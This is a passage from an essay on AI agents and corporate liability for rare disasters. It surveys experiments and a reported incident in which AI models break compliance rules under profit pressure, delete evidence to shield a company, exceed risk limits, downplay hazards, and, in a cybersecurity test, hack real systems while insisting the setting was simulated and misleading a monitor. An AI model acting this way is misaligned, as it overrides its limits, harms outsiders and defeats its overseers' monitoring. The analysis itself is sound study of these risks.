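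s > (a − b)y

which means that the manager's personal loss must exceed the part of the firm's loss that the manager escapes. With a at 1%, b at 0.5% and s at $10 million, the break-even point is a firm worth $2 billion.

| Firm's assets | Manager's care | Probability with manager | Agent's care | Probability with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4 million | 0.67% | $0 | 1% |
| $10 billion | $18 million | 0.17% | $23 million | 0.1% |

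Delegation makes the poorer firm more dangerous and the richer one safer, even though the manager and the agent are the same in both. The result for the richer firm depends on the agent counting damages and judging their probability well. An agent whose objective leaves out damages takes no care at either firm. The case for delegating is stronger if the manager was overconfident.

Some people may still have something to lose after decisions are delegated to an AI agent. According to *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, harm caused by AI can lead to claims against directors and officers, so someone who approved the agent may still be risking their career. That person is further from the decision than the plant manager who used to make it, and may never learn that the agent weighed an inspection against a month's profit.

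A firm could restore the lost restraint by telling its agent to treat a disaster as a $2 billion loss, as the first manager in the illustration did. But the $1 billion firm's shareholders would then give up the $2 million they saved by replacing that manager.

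## How AI agents respond to penalties and to rare large losses

An instruction to treat a disaster as a $2 billion loss works only if the agent acts on it. Researchers have begun to measure how AI agents, which can't suffer a penalty, respond when they read about one. Most of this work dates from 2026.

### Fines that exist only in the instructions

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had each of twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. The instructions included a note from the legal department that a state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. When the note mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier.

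In another version, the note added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule, so the fine could not outweigh the saving even if an audit were certain. Gemini 3 Flash then chose a certified supplier only 34% of the time, and Gemma 4 only 48%. When the note described an audit as likely and the fine as $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash again chose one every time. Five models always obeyed the rule, even with the small fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance to a study of daycare centres, where more parents picked up their children late after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated the fine as a price.

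So a penalty can change what an AI agent does, but this response is unhelpful when the firm is judgment-proof. If the chemical company accurately told such an agent that the risk of an explosion cost the company $50,000 a year, the agent might skip inspections it would have ordered under a plain rule.

Other pressures often outweighed the fine. When the note only stated that the regulation existed, a board policy of putting cost first cut compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models, regardless of the size of the fine. With the small fine, a colleague's urgent deadline cut compliance to 9% or less in all twelve models. A firm's liability can therefore fail to influence the agent's choice even when the instructions state it explicitly. The fine and the chance of an audit always rose together, so the experiment did not test the tail-risk case, in which a penalty is enormous but very unlikely.

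Other evidence on penalties is mixed. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a model simulated crime in several countries, and crime rates fell as the described punishments became more severe. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in a game where four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. Letting players punish each other raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it slightly lowered the models' contributions. However, the models tended to punish the most conspicuous contributors, so the game doesn't show how they would respond to well-aimed punishment. *Business Arena* (2026) fined agents in a simulated marketplace for trading without approval. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged $51,750. Because every model faced the same rules, the results show which models were reliable but not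 whether the fines affected their reliability.

An AI agent can respond to a described penalty without having anything to lose. In the purchasing test, the company would have paid the fine, and the model would have lost nothing whichever supplier it chose. The model responded to a sentence in its instructions, and whoever writes the instructions can soften or delete that sentence. A plant manager's fear of prison doesn't depend on the employer mentioning it. A firm can use an agent's sensitivity to penalties to make the agent take the firm's liability into account, but that sensitivity adds no restraint that the firm did not choose.

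Mentioning liability can also encourage an agent to hide evidence. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a model instructed to maximise a company's profit explained that it was deleting evidence of a crime to protect the company from civil and criminal liability. When the researchers mentioned this protection in the instructions, the models cited it very clearly. In Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's terms, such an agent helps the company become a disappearing defendant.

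### Choices between gambles

Economists measure attitudes to risk by finding the smallest sure payment that someone would accept in place of a gamble. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used this method on nine recent models and a series of older ones from OpenAI. The basic gamble was a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which a risk-neutral player values at 10. GPT-4.1 accepted about 7.6 tokens in place of the gamble. GPT-5.6 accepted about 9.5, which is as close to neutral as the test could show, because the sure payments rose in whole tokens.

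Newer models also gave steadier answers when the wording changed. Mikaelson and colleagues think both trends occur because newer models more often just calculate the average payoff. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens depending on how the researchers presented the choice, and it was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios.

The models' choices also depended on the size of the stakes and on who was affected. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, four leading models became more cautious. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 15% of the average payoff to avoid the gamble, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 8%. Five of the nine models changed their choices according to who would receive the tokens, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for any other recipient. When a scenario stated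 that a bad result would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank, models that chose the cautious option kept choosing it however the researchers reworded the question. This suggests that an agent might refuse a gamble that endangered a town if its instructions made the danger explicit.

Earlier studies found more human-like caution. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reported moderate risk aversion in the models whose choices it could describe reliably. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that five models' willingness to take risks depended on the scenario in which the choice was presented. More recently, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that assigning agents a simple persona was enough to shift their risk taking systematically. A firm could cause such a shift by accident when it describes the agent's role.

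People typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports ratios between 0.9 and 1.6 for nine models. A firm that delegates a manager's decisions to an AI may therefore also lose the restraint that comes from the manager's dislike of losses.

None of these results covers a rare disaster. Mikaelson and colleagues used even odds throughout and say that researchers should also study very unlikely, extreme outcomes. The player could not lose money in their gambles, because the bad result still paid half the average. But the results suggest that ordinary caution would not save the town. The chemical company's gain from skipping inspections is twenty times its own expected loss, so an agent that counted only the company's money would order inspections only if it were extremely cautious. The measured caution is much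 weaker than that. Hadfield and Koh warned in December 2025 that evidence on AI behaviour was insufficient and might not hold for later models, and the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 supports their warning.

### When the objective leaves out the loss

An AI agent may neglect a rare disaster because its objective omits the loss, because it misjudges the probability, or because it pursues its task recklessly despite the danger. Only the first cause can be an instance of the judgment-proof problem, and only when the objective omits the loss because the firm would not have to pay it. The other two can affect an agent even if its firm could pay the full loss.

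A coin game in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to a test of that mechanism. The player starts with $1 and has three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1. A golden coin pays $10 or costs $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the player runs out of money. If players had to pay any debt in full, starting with silver would lead to a final balance of $4, while starting with gold would average $2 at best. If players can't lose more than they have, starting with gold is better, with an average of $6.88 against $6.50 for starting with silver.

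Three reasoning models of the time, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold. o3's stated reason was that bankruptcy capped the loss. All three chose silver when instructed to answer quickly, and so did two models without extended reasoning. More reasoning therefore made the models better at exploiting the cap. With ten rounds to play, every model chose silver, because going bankrupt would mean missing the later rounds. A company with a valuable future has a similar reason for restraint.

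Jarne Ornia and colleagues also proved that a bigger penalty for the bad outcome does not help if the agent expects to lose no more than its budget. The designer has to reward a safe alternative instead, and there may not be one. The coin game is only a demonstration. The researchers did not aim for statistically reliable results, the odds were even, the instructions asked for the highest expected return, and the scenario had no victim.

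Business simulations show more generally what happens when a target leaves something out. When *Vending-Bench* (2025) was published, models still struggled to keep a business going. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to restock a vending machine and then tried to close the business. Recent models are more competent, but some break risk limits in pursuit of a target. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models jobs such as managing a portfolio. With only a return target, two of them exceeded a limit on risky holdings in 92% and 94% of their decisions, though none of the eight exceeded it when a user openly asked them to. Some agents that obeyed the rules at first began to break them as their targets rose over 30 periods.

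In *CoffeeBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a coffee roaster whose board judged it only on revenue. It offered to swap coffee with a competitor at $1,000 a kilogram so that both could record large sales. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra carried out such trades, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined under the same target. The objective therefore strongly affects what an agent does but does not fully determine it. Neither simulation varied how much the firm could pay, so the models may have ignored losses that a rich firm would have wanted them to count.

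### When no agent in a team owns the problem

A loss can also be left out of a decision when a firm divides the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task set a target of catching 95% of cases but a budget too small to meet it, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

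With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, noticed fewer harmful results, and fixed fewer of those they noticed. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap.

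They explained less in a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the same team's work on another task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. The study covered only Claude models.

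The overall goal in these tasks included safety, but each agent's assignment covered only one part of the program. A chemical company could likewise tell its system of agents to count the full cost of an explosion and still have no agent that follows the instruction. Unlike the judgment-proof problem, this could happen even at a company with unlimited assets.

### When the agent misjudges the danger

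An agent that counts losses in full can still neglect a loss if it underestimates how likely or serious it is. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that five models distorted probabilities more than people did in a gambling task. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates of ransomware risk from human experts and from models imitating experts. The human experts allowed more room for extreme outcomes as they considered more capable AI, while the models' estimates stayed closer to the middle. Nobody knows the true risk, so the models may have been right, but a firm that relied on them would allow less for extreme losses.

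A profit target can change how an agent describes a danger. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on ambiguous documents from an invented manufacturer. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was below the reporting threshold. When instructed to maximise profitability, the models recommended sending 61% of cases to the board, down from 74% without the instruction, and rated the same problems as less severe. An instruction to put safety first caused no such shift.

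The effect varied widely, and three of the eight models barely changed. According to So, every model reported a clear danger, such as an immediate fire hazard, whatever its instructions. The finding matters for tail risk because early signs of a rare disaster are often ambiguous. If a firm asks the same agent to estimate a danger and weigh it against profit, the estimate may be biased.

The most serious real example comes from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September 2026. The instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from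 one of them to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of that evidence to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing. The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which missed the incident when Anthropic later tested the system on a record of it. A firm that checks for neglected risks by reading its agent's explanations could be misled in the same way.

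### When the agent presses on regardless

Misjudgment does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming without checking that the exercise allowed it. It was much less likely to proceed when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic describes this willingness to risk harm in narrow pursuit of a task as recklessness.

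In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulated models had orders to carry out a cyberattack and lacked the safeguards of the released versions, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a purchasing or production agent would behave recklessly.

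Nothing in the incidents suggests that a limit on liability played any part. The models' tasks did not include weighing damages, and Anthropic could have paid for far more harm than occurred. Even a company that could pay for every explosion would be in danger from an agent that noticed the pressure rising and kept the plant running to meet a deadline.

### The missing experiment

No published study directly tests whether an AI agent takes less care to prevent a rare disaster when its firm can pay for less of the harm. Such a study would change only the firm's assets and keep the harm and its probability fixed. The agents could face the chemical company's original choice about inspections, with the company's assets set between $50 million and $10 billion in different runs. One group of agents would be told to maximise production profit, and the other to maximise profit after paying any damages.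 The table gives the assets at which each group should start ordering inspections.

| How the agent behaves | Told to maximise production profit | Told to maximise profit after damages |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its objective and judges the odds correctly | Never inspects | $1 billion |
| Follows its objective but thinks the explosion half as likely | Never inspects | $2 billion |
| Pursues profit recklessly | Never inspects | Never inspects |
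| Counts the town's loss whatever its objective | Always inspects | Always inspects |

A switch near $1 billion in the last column would be the judgment-proof effect. The researchers could detect a misjudged probability by giving the agent maintenance records instead of the odds and asking it to estimate the odds before choosing. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) offers a way to separate how risky a model thinks a situation is from what it decides to do.

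A second set of runs would make the explosion rarer and larger while keeping the expected harm at $5 million. A company with $50 million would expect to pay $5 million for a one-in-ten chance of $50 million in harm, but only $500 for a one-in-100,000 chance of $500 billion in harm. An agent that counted all the harm would inspect in both cases, while one that counted only the company's payments would inspect only in the first.

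The agents would also need to treat the plant as real, which is hard to ensure after the cybersecurity incidents. Human managers should face the same choices, to show what changes when delegating them to AI agents.

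## When the loss never reaches the firm

An agent told to maximise profit after damages has to estimate those damages, and for a rich company the estimate depends on how likely victims are to win in court. Suppose the chemical company has $10 billion, enough to pay for the whole $5 billion explosion. Each year, skipping the inspections earns it an extra $1 million and adds $5 million of expected harm. The agent keeps the inspections if the company expects victims to win every time. But if the company expects them to win less than one time in five, the extra damages it expects to pay fall below $1 million and the agent skips the inspections, as it would for the company with $50 million.

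A company could reach such an estimate because no human at the firm did anything wrong, or because it could blame the developer of its AI. It could also put the plant in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

### When no employee is at fault

Most corporate liability, civil and criminal, requires a mental state, such as a purpose to discriminate or knowledge of inside information. Courts usually attribute an employee's mental state to the company under *respondeat superior*, the main American doctrine of vicarious liability. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argued on the Oxford Law Blogs that this method fails when an algorithm makes the decision. An algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state, so the court has nothing to attribute to the company, even if the company's conduct looks as deliberate as a person's would.

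Diamantis's examples include a trading algorithm that uses inside information and rival retailers' pricing algorithms that settle on the same inflated prices. If an employee had deliberately programmed an algorithm to commit either offence, the company would be liable in the ordinary way. Diamantis thinks that no such employee exists in most cases. A programmer's carelessness makes the company liable only where the law requires no more than carelessness, and an algorithm that taught itself to make decisions can cause harm even if everyone who worked on it was innocent.

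He fears that companies will therefore automate too early. Safe algorithms take years to train and test, and a company that is liable for misconduct by its employees but not by its algorithms has a reason to switch before testing is finished. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, adds that some companies have already found the loophole and are automating quickly to limit their liability. This motive is hard to verify, because companies would also automate to save on wages under any liability rule.

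His remedy is to treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. If such an "employed algorithm" causes harm, the company is liable just as if a human employee had caused it. A court would have to decide what a person who behaved that way would have known or intended, but not whether the algorithm has a mind. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated while it was breaking into a real company's database. A human employee who sincerely believed the same thing might not have intended to hack anyone, so the comparison could leave the court with no intent to attribute.

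Jones Walker, a law firm, describes a reply by Gervais and Nay, who think the problem disappears "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically." They point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. But courts give a company the intent of its people, and Diamantis is worried about cases in which those people had none, so the example of companies is weaker than it seems. Contract law is a better precedent because it holds people to the objective meaning of their words, whatever they privately meant.

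### What victims and prosecutors would have to show

Most of Diamantis's examples don't closely resemble tail risk, because the survivors of an explosion don't need to prove that anyone wanted it to happen. The table shows how four kinds of liability apply to the rich chemical company in two situations.

| Ground of liability | Managers knew the agent could cancel inspections | The agent failed in a way nobody could have foreseen |
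|---|---|---|
| Crime requiring intent or knowledge | Only if someone also knew of the danger | No |
| Negligence by the company | Yes | No, if the company took reasonable care |
| Product liability of the developer | Only if the agent was defective | Only if the agent was defective, which is harder to show |
| Vicarious liability for the agent | No | No |

Criminal law has the widest gap. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. In the same report, Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable. Weil (2026) still regards liability as a promising way to control such agents in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, provided that legislators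 change the law.

Negligence leaves much less of a gap, because the deploying firm is already responsible for its tools. A company cannot escape liability by blaming a faulty boiler it installed, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case treated the airline's chatbot in much the same way. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Martin Petrin, a professor of corporate governance at York University in Toronto, argues that true gaps are possible but "likely rare", because the harm can usually be traced to a company's own failure in designing, testing, choosing or supervising the AI. The two exceptions he finds are cases where everybody took reasonable care and unforeseeable harm happened anyway, and cases where the offence requires a specific intent or knowledge that nobody had and victims cannot rely on negligence instead.

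Even if these gaps are rare among lawsuits, they could account for much of the harm, because unprecedented disasters are the most likely to fall within the first exception. The gaps may also be wider in some countries. Petrin explains that in Canada and the UK, except under strict liability, a company is liable for harm to outsiders only through a wrong committed by a human. Some American courts have instead combined the acts or knowledge of several employees, none of whom was individually to blame. Petrin would go further and have companies owe their own duty to use AI safely.

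Under product liability, the developer can be strictly liable, but victims must normally show that the product was defective. Foreseeability affects that judgment too. An agent that skipped inspections because its deployer told it to maximise earnings may have worked as designed.

Vicarious liability makes a careful employer pay for harm caused by a careless employee. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for a system that commits no legal wrong. The resulting gap is smaller in practice than it seems, because victims can still sue the company for its own negligence. But if the company replaces a careless plant operator with an AI agent, it pays only when the company itself was careless. It therefore loses some of its reason to limit a dangerous activity that it runs with reasonable care.

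Court decisions so far mostly support Petrin. Judges have looked at how companies designed, controlled and warned about their systems, not at whether an AI's act was wrongful in itself. One American court found that Google and Character Technologies owed a duty of care after a chatbot allegedly caused a child's suicide, and the parties later settled. Another ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over ChatGPT's statements. These cases concern kinds of harm that companies could anticipate, so they are weaker evidence about how courts would treat a new kind of disaster.

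### What directors owe

Courts hearing claims against directors over harm done by AI have little precedent on what directors' duties require. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must set up a system for detecting serious risks and respond to its warnings. They are liable only if they "utterly" failed to set one up or consciously failed to monitor it. Delaware courts have, however, become more open to claims about risks central to the business. In a 2026 case about directors' duties, the Federal Court of Australia accepted that AI may help directors understand their papers, but held that it "cannot displace judgment".

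Petrin argues that lawsuits over AI harms should show directors what these duties require. Once a court has held one company liable for a harmful chatbot, another company's board can hardly claim it had no warning. But there is no earlier judgment to warn boards about a disaster that has never occurred, and Petrin accepts that it is harder to show managers breached their duties when the harm was hard to foresee.

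Petrin expects that managers' personal fault may eventually play only a marginal role, with companies directly liable for their systems. That change would do little harm at a firm that can pay for the damage it causes, but it could make a firm with few assets more dangerous, because a manager's fear of personal loss may be the main restraint on tail risk there.

### Developer and deployer

In October 2026 the American government was relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He also said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, ordered companies to disclose incidents involving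 their models and repair any harm.

The policy left open which company would pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, explains that both the developer and the deployer shape what a model does, and that few precedents settle how to divide the blame or how careful each must be. Victims can sue both, so blaming each other doesn't automatically let both companies escape liability. But victims may be unable to prove whose carelessness caused the harm, or may be able to prove it only against a company that has no money.

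The second problem also affects whether anyone fixes a dangerous model. Suppose the original chemical company, with its $50 million, skips the inspections, and the developer could spend $200,000 to change the agent and cut the yearly chance of an explosion from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. The change would prevent $4.5 million of expected harm a year. If only the chemical company is liable, it saves $45,000 of that, so it would not pay the developer to make the change. A liable developer with enough money to cover the harm would save the full $4.5 million.

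In a model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, asserts that leading developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to deployers who can do little to test the models. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Anthropic's uncapped indemnities show that contracts can also move liability towards the developer. Either way, a contract between two companies does not bind the people of the town. If they can sue the developer, it must pay them and then try to recover the money from a chemical company that owns $50 million. A contract that passes liability to the deployer therefore protects the developer well against small claims but badly against a catastrophe, unless the law gives victims no claim against the developer.

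Members of Congress have proposed several answers:

- **The Hawley–Murphy bill** concerns hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both the operators and the developers of agents liable, in criminal as well as civil law. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
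- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them.
- **The AI LEAD Act** treats AI systems as products. A summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee explains that deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

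The AI LEAD Act addresses the risk that a developer can't pay. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes a provision that would let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent. A rich deployer would therefore have some reason to avoid models from developers that might go bankrupt. How well this protects victims depends on when the court checks the developer's solvency, because a developer that is solvent when the first victim sues may be bankrupt by the time thousands of others have won.

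Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that making developers strictly liable might not work, might curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. This last effect would not necessarily make anyone less safe, because a developer that has to pay for harm its customers cause with an agent may prefer to run the agent itself, and it would then both control the precautions and bear the loss.

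By November the administration had partly changed course. In *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, Eastland (2026) reports that on 12 November task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least twelve months so that companies would report serious incidents. The advice could weaken a company's legal motive to avoid looking for failures, but it concerned only action by regulators, so victims could still use what a company reports to sue it.

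The European Union has a clearer rule for developers in its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026. According to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, an anonymous online summary, the directive explicitly classes AI and software as products, with strict liability if they are defective, but how courts will apply it to the failures of AI agents is unsettled. Claimants need not find a guilty employee but must still show a defect, so the directive could be hard to apply to an agent that faithfully pursued a reckless deployer's objective.

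### Shielding assets with debt

Even a perfect liability rule fails if the liable company has arranged to own nothing. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with New York taxis in the 1990s, when accidents rose by 41% and many injured bystanders could not collect what juries had awarded them. One man won $3.2 million for a permanent disability and settled for $132,000. A taxi licence, or medallion, was worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so much against it that victims who seized it got almost nothing. Owners of large fleets also split them into many companies with two or three medallions each.

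In their scaled-down example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value and brings in another $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Taking care requires $18 worth of effort from the owner and lowers the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, so it is well worth doing. Whether the owner takes care depends on how much they borrow and on whether the lender or the victim gets paid first.

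| Loan | Most the owner can lose in an accident | Takes care? | Chance of accident | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, lender paid first | $200 | Yes | 10% | $200 |
| $300, victim paid first | $167 | No | 20% | $500 |
| $500, lender paid first | $0 | No | 20% | $0 |

Paying the lender before the victim leaves less money for the victim but makes an accident less likely. A lender who ranks behind the victim charges interest to cover the risk, which leaves the owner with less to lose. If the owner has $167 at stake, cutting the chance of an accident by ten percentage points is worth $16.70 to the owner, which is less than the $18 the effort costs.

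With the third loan, the owner borrows another $200 against the taxi's future income and spends it at once, so an accident costs them nothing. They end up with $200 for certain, whereas with the smaller loan and proper care they would expect $162. Of the $38 difference, $18 is the effort they save and $20 is what victims would have received on average. A company can do the same by borrowing heavily and paying the money to its shareholders. If the cash stayed in the company, victims could still claim it. Che and Spier show that even a firm rich enough to pay for any harm it might cause may make itself judgment-proof in this way.

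They propose limiting how much debt can rank ahead of victims. In the example, the limit would be $300, the amount the business needs. Any further loan would rank behind victims, so it would not shield the owner's money, and the owner would have no reason to take it. Setting the limit requires knowing how much a business needs to borrow, which is easy for a taxi business but much harder for a company that rents computing power and could plausibly spend almost any amount on it.

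### Hiring someone with nothing to lose

A rich company can keep its assets and still try to avoid liability by paying a poor one to do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins believed many American manufacturers had done this. In *Liability and organizational choice*, Brooks (2002) explains that this can backfire because a nearly insolvent contractor takes too little care and causes more accidents, some of which the hiring company may have to pay for. After the *Exxon Valdez* disaster led to greater liability for oil spills, oil companies contracted out less of their work.

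The rich chemical company's choice shows when each outcome is likely. If it hands the plant to a contractor with very little money, the contractor will skip the inspections. The company could gain up to $1 million a year through a lower price, but its expected liability is the $5 million of expected harm multiplied by the chance that courts make it pay. Contracting out is worthwhile only if that chance is below about one in five. An oil company whose name is on the cargo may expect to pay, while a manufacturer may not expect to if its former contractor's workers fall ill twenty years later. This could reconcile Brooks with Ringleb and Wiggins, though neither study tested it.

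Legal rules can push companies to use contractors. Vicarious liability covers employees but generally not independent contractors, and courts distinguish the two partly by how much control the company has over the worker. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that this discourages companies from controlling workers, even where control is the best way to make them careful. The rule also encourages companies to hire contractors who could not pay a judgment.

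The same objection applies to Diamantis's employed algorithms. If a company is liable for an algorithm only when it exercises substantial control, it can reduce its liability by giving up control. It might buy plant scheduling as a service from a small outside firm and never see the agent's instructions. A rich firm's main advantage with an AI agent is that it can specify and check how much care the agent takes, so a rule that penalised control would discourage the arrangement most likely to be safe. Making the company liable for any agent it benefits from, whoever controls the agent, would avoid this problem.

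### An AI-run subsidiary from set-up to bankruptcy

In a thought experiment, Armour and Eidenmueller's *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2019) considered a company with few assets and no people running it. They expected the first such companies to be "self-driving subsidiaries", which perform one narrow function for a parent company. They thought these would obviously appeal to a parent that wanted to avoid liability, because there would no longer be "a point of human contact" for wrongs against outsiders.

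Suppose a manufacturer worth $10 billion creates a subsidiary to run the chemical plant. The parent still owns the plant, worth $40 million, and rents it to the subsidiary, which starts with $10 million in cash. Che and Spier treat this arrangement as equivalent to a loan that ranks ahead of victims' claims, because the parent's property stays out of the subsidiary's bankruptcy. The parent authorises an AI agent to schedule production and tells it to maximise the subsidiary's profit, net of any damages the subsidiary pays. If company law requires a human director, the parent appoints an employee who signs the accounts once a year.

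The agent finds that skipping inspections earns an extra $1 million a year and exposes the subsidiary to an expected loss of $10,000, so it skips them. Nobody at the parent has to ask for this or know about it. The parent takes each year's profit as rent and dividends, so the subsidiary never holds more than its original $10 million. Over twenty years the parent would collect an extra $20 million, with about a 2% chance of an explosion in that time.

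In the twelfth year the plant explodes and causes $5 billion in harm. The townspeople sue the subsidiary and win easily, because a careful operator would have inspected the plant. The subsidiary files for bankruptcy. The parent owns what remains of the plant. If all of the subsidiary's cash goes to the townspeople, they recover a fifth of a cent for each dollar they lost.

They then turn to the parent, but it is difficult to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil without something like fraud. A better argument is that the parent was itself negligent when it chose the agent's objective and let the agent cancel inspections. Petrin expects courts to look for this kind of organisational failure. They might also argue by analogy with *Bestfoods*, a toxic-waste case in which the Supreme Court held that parents remain liable for facilities they operate directly. If head office configured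 and updated the agent, a court could decide that the parent was operating the plant through it. But a parent that anticipated this argument would have a reason to leave the agent alone after setting it up, even if closer supervision would have revealed the missing inspections.

A parent could do nearly all of this with a human plant manager, and companies did so long before AI. But the manager might have refused to skip the inspections, and prosecutors could have questioned or charged the manager afterwards. A taxi owner with a hundred companies also had to pay people to run them. One AI agent might run a hundred subsidiaries for little more than the cost of running one, so a parent could divide its dangerous work into much smaller pieces.

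Legislators could require every company to have human directors. Armour and Eidenmueller point out that such a rule would exist mainly to protect outsiders, whereas they see most company law as a way to help investors and managers do business together. They also warn that competition between jurisdictions makes it harder for lawmakers to respond, since a parent could set up its subsidiary wherever the rules were loosest. A director who signs the accounts once a year would satisfy the requirement without learning anything about inspections.

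The parent's directors are still human, and Armour and Eidenmueller note that unhappy investors could sue them for deciding to automate the subsidiary. The investors would be suing over what the parent lost, at most the $40 million plant and $10 million in cash, not over the town's $5 billion.

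## Mandatory liability insurance

The subsidiary that ran the chemical plant could skip inspections because it had only $10 million to lose and nobody with more at stake had a say in how it operated. Suppose the law had required it to carry $1 billion of liability insurance to operate. An insurer would then owe the town up to $1 billion after an explosion, so it would have good reason to check whether anyone was inspecting the plant and to set the premium accordingly.

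### Why a judgment-proof firm does not insure

A judgment-proof party gains little from buying insurance, because most of the benefit goes to its victims. In Shavell's example, someone with $10,000 has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000. If they buy $1,000 of cover at a fair premium of $100, they still lose the remaining $9,900 in an accident, so their expected cost rises to $1,090. The extra $90 pays for compensation that victims would not otherwise have received.

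A mandate makes such a party pay for more of the harm it risks. In another of Shavell's examples, a party with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Its expected payment without insurance is $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, an insurer that aims to break even charges $5,000. The party could not pay for all the harm, but it can pay the premium, which is due whether or not an accident happens. If the activity earns the party only $3,000, the mandate removes its incentive to go ahead.

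The premium can also give the party a reason to take care. Without insurance, the party gains only $100 by lowering the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. With insurance, the premium on $500,000 of cover falls by $500 if the insurer notices the improvement.

### If the insurer can see how careful the firm is

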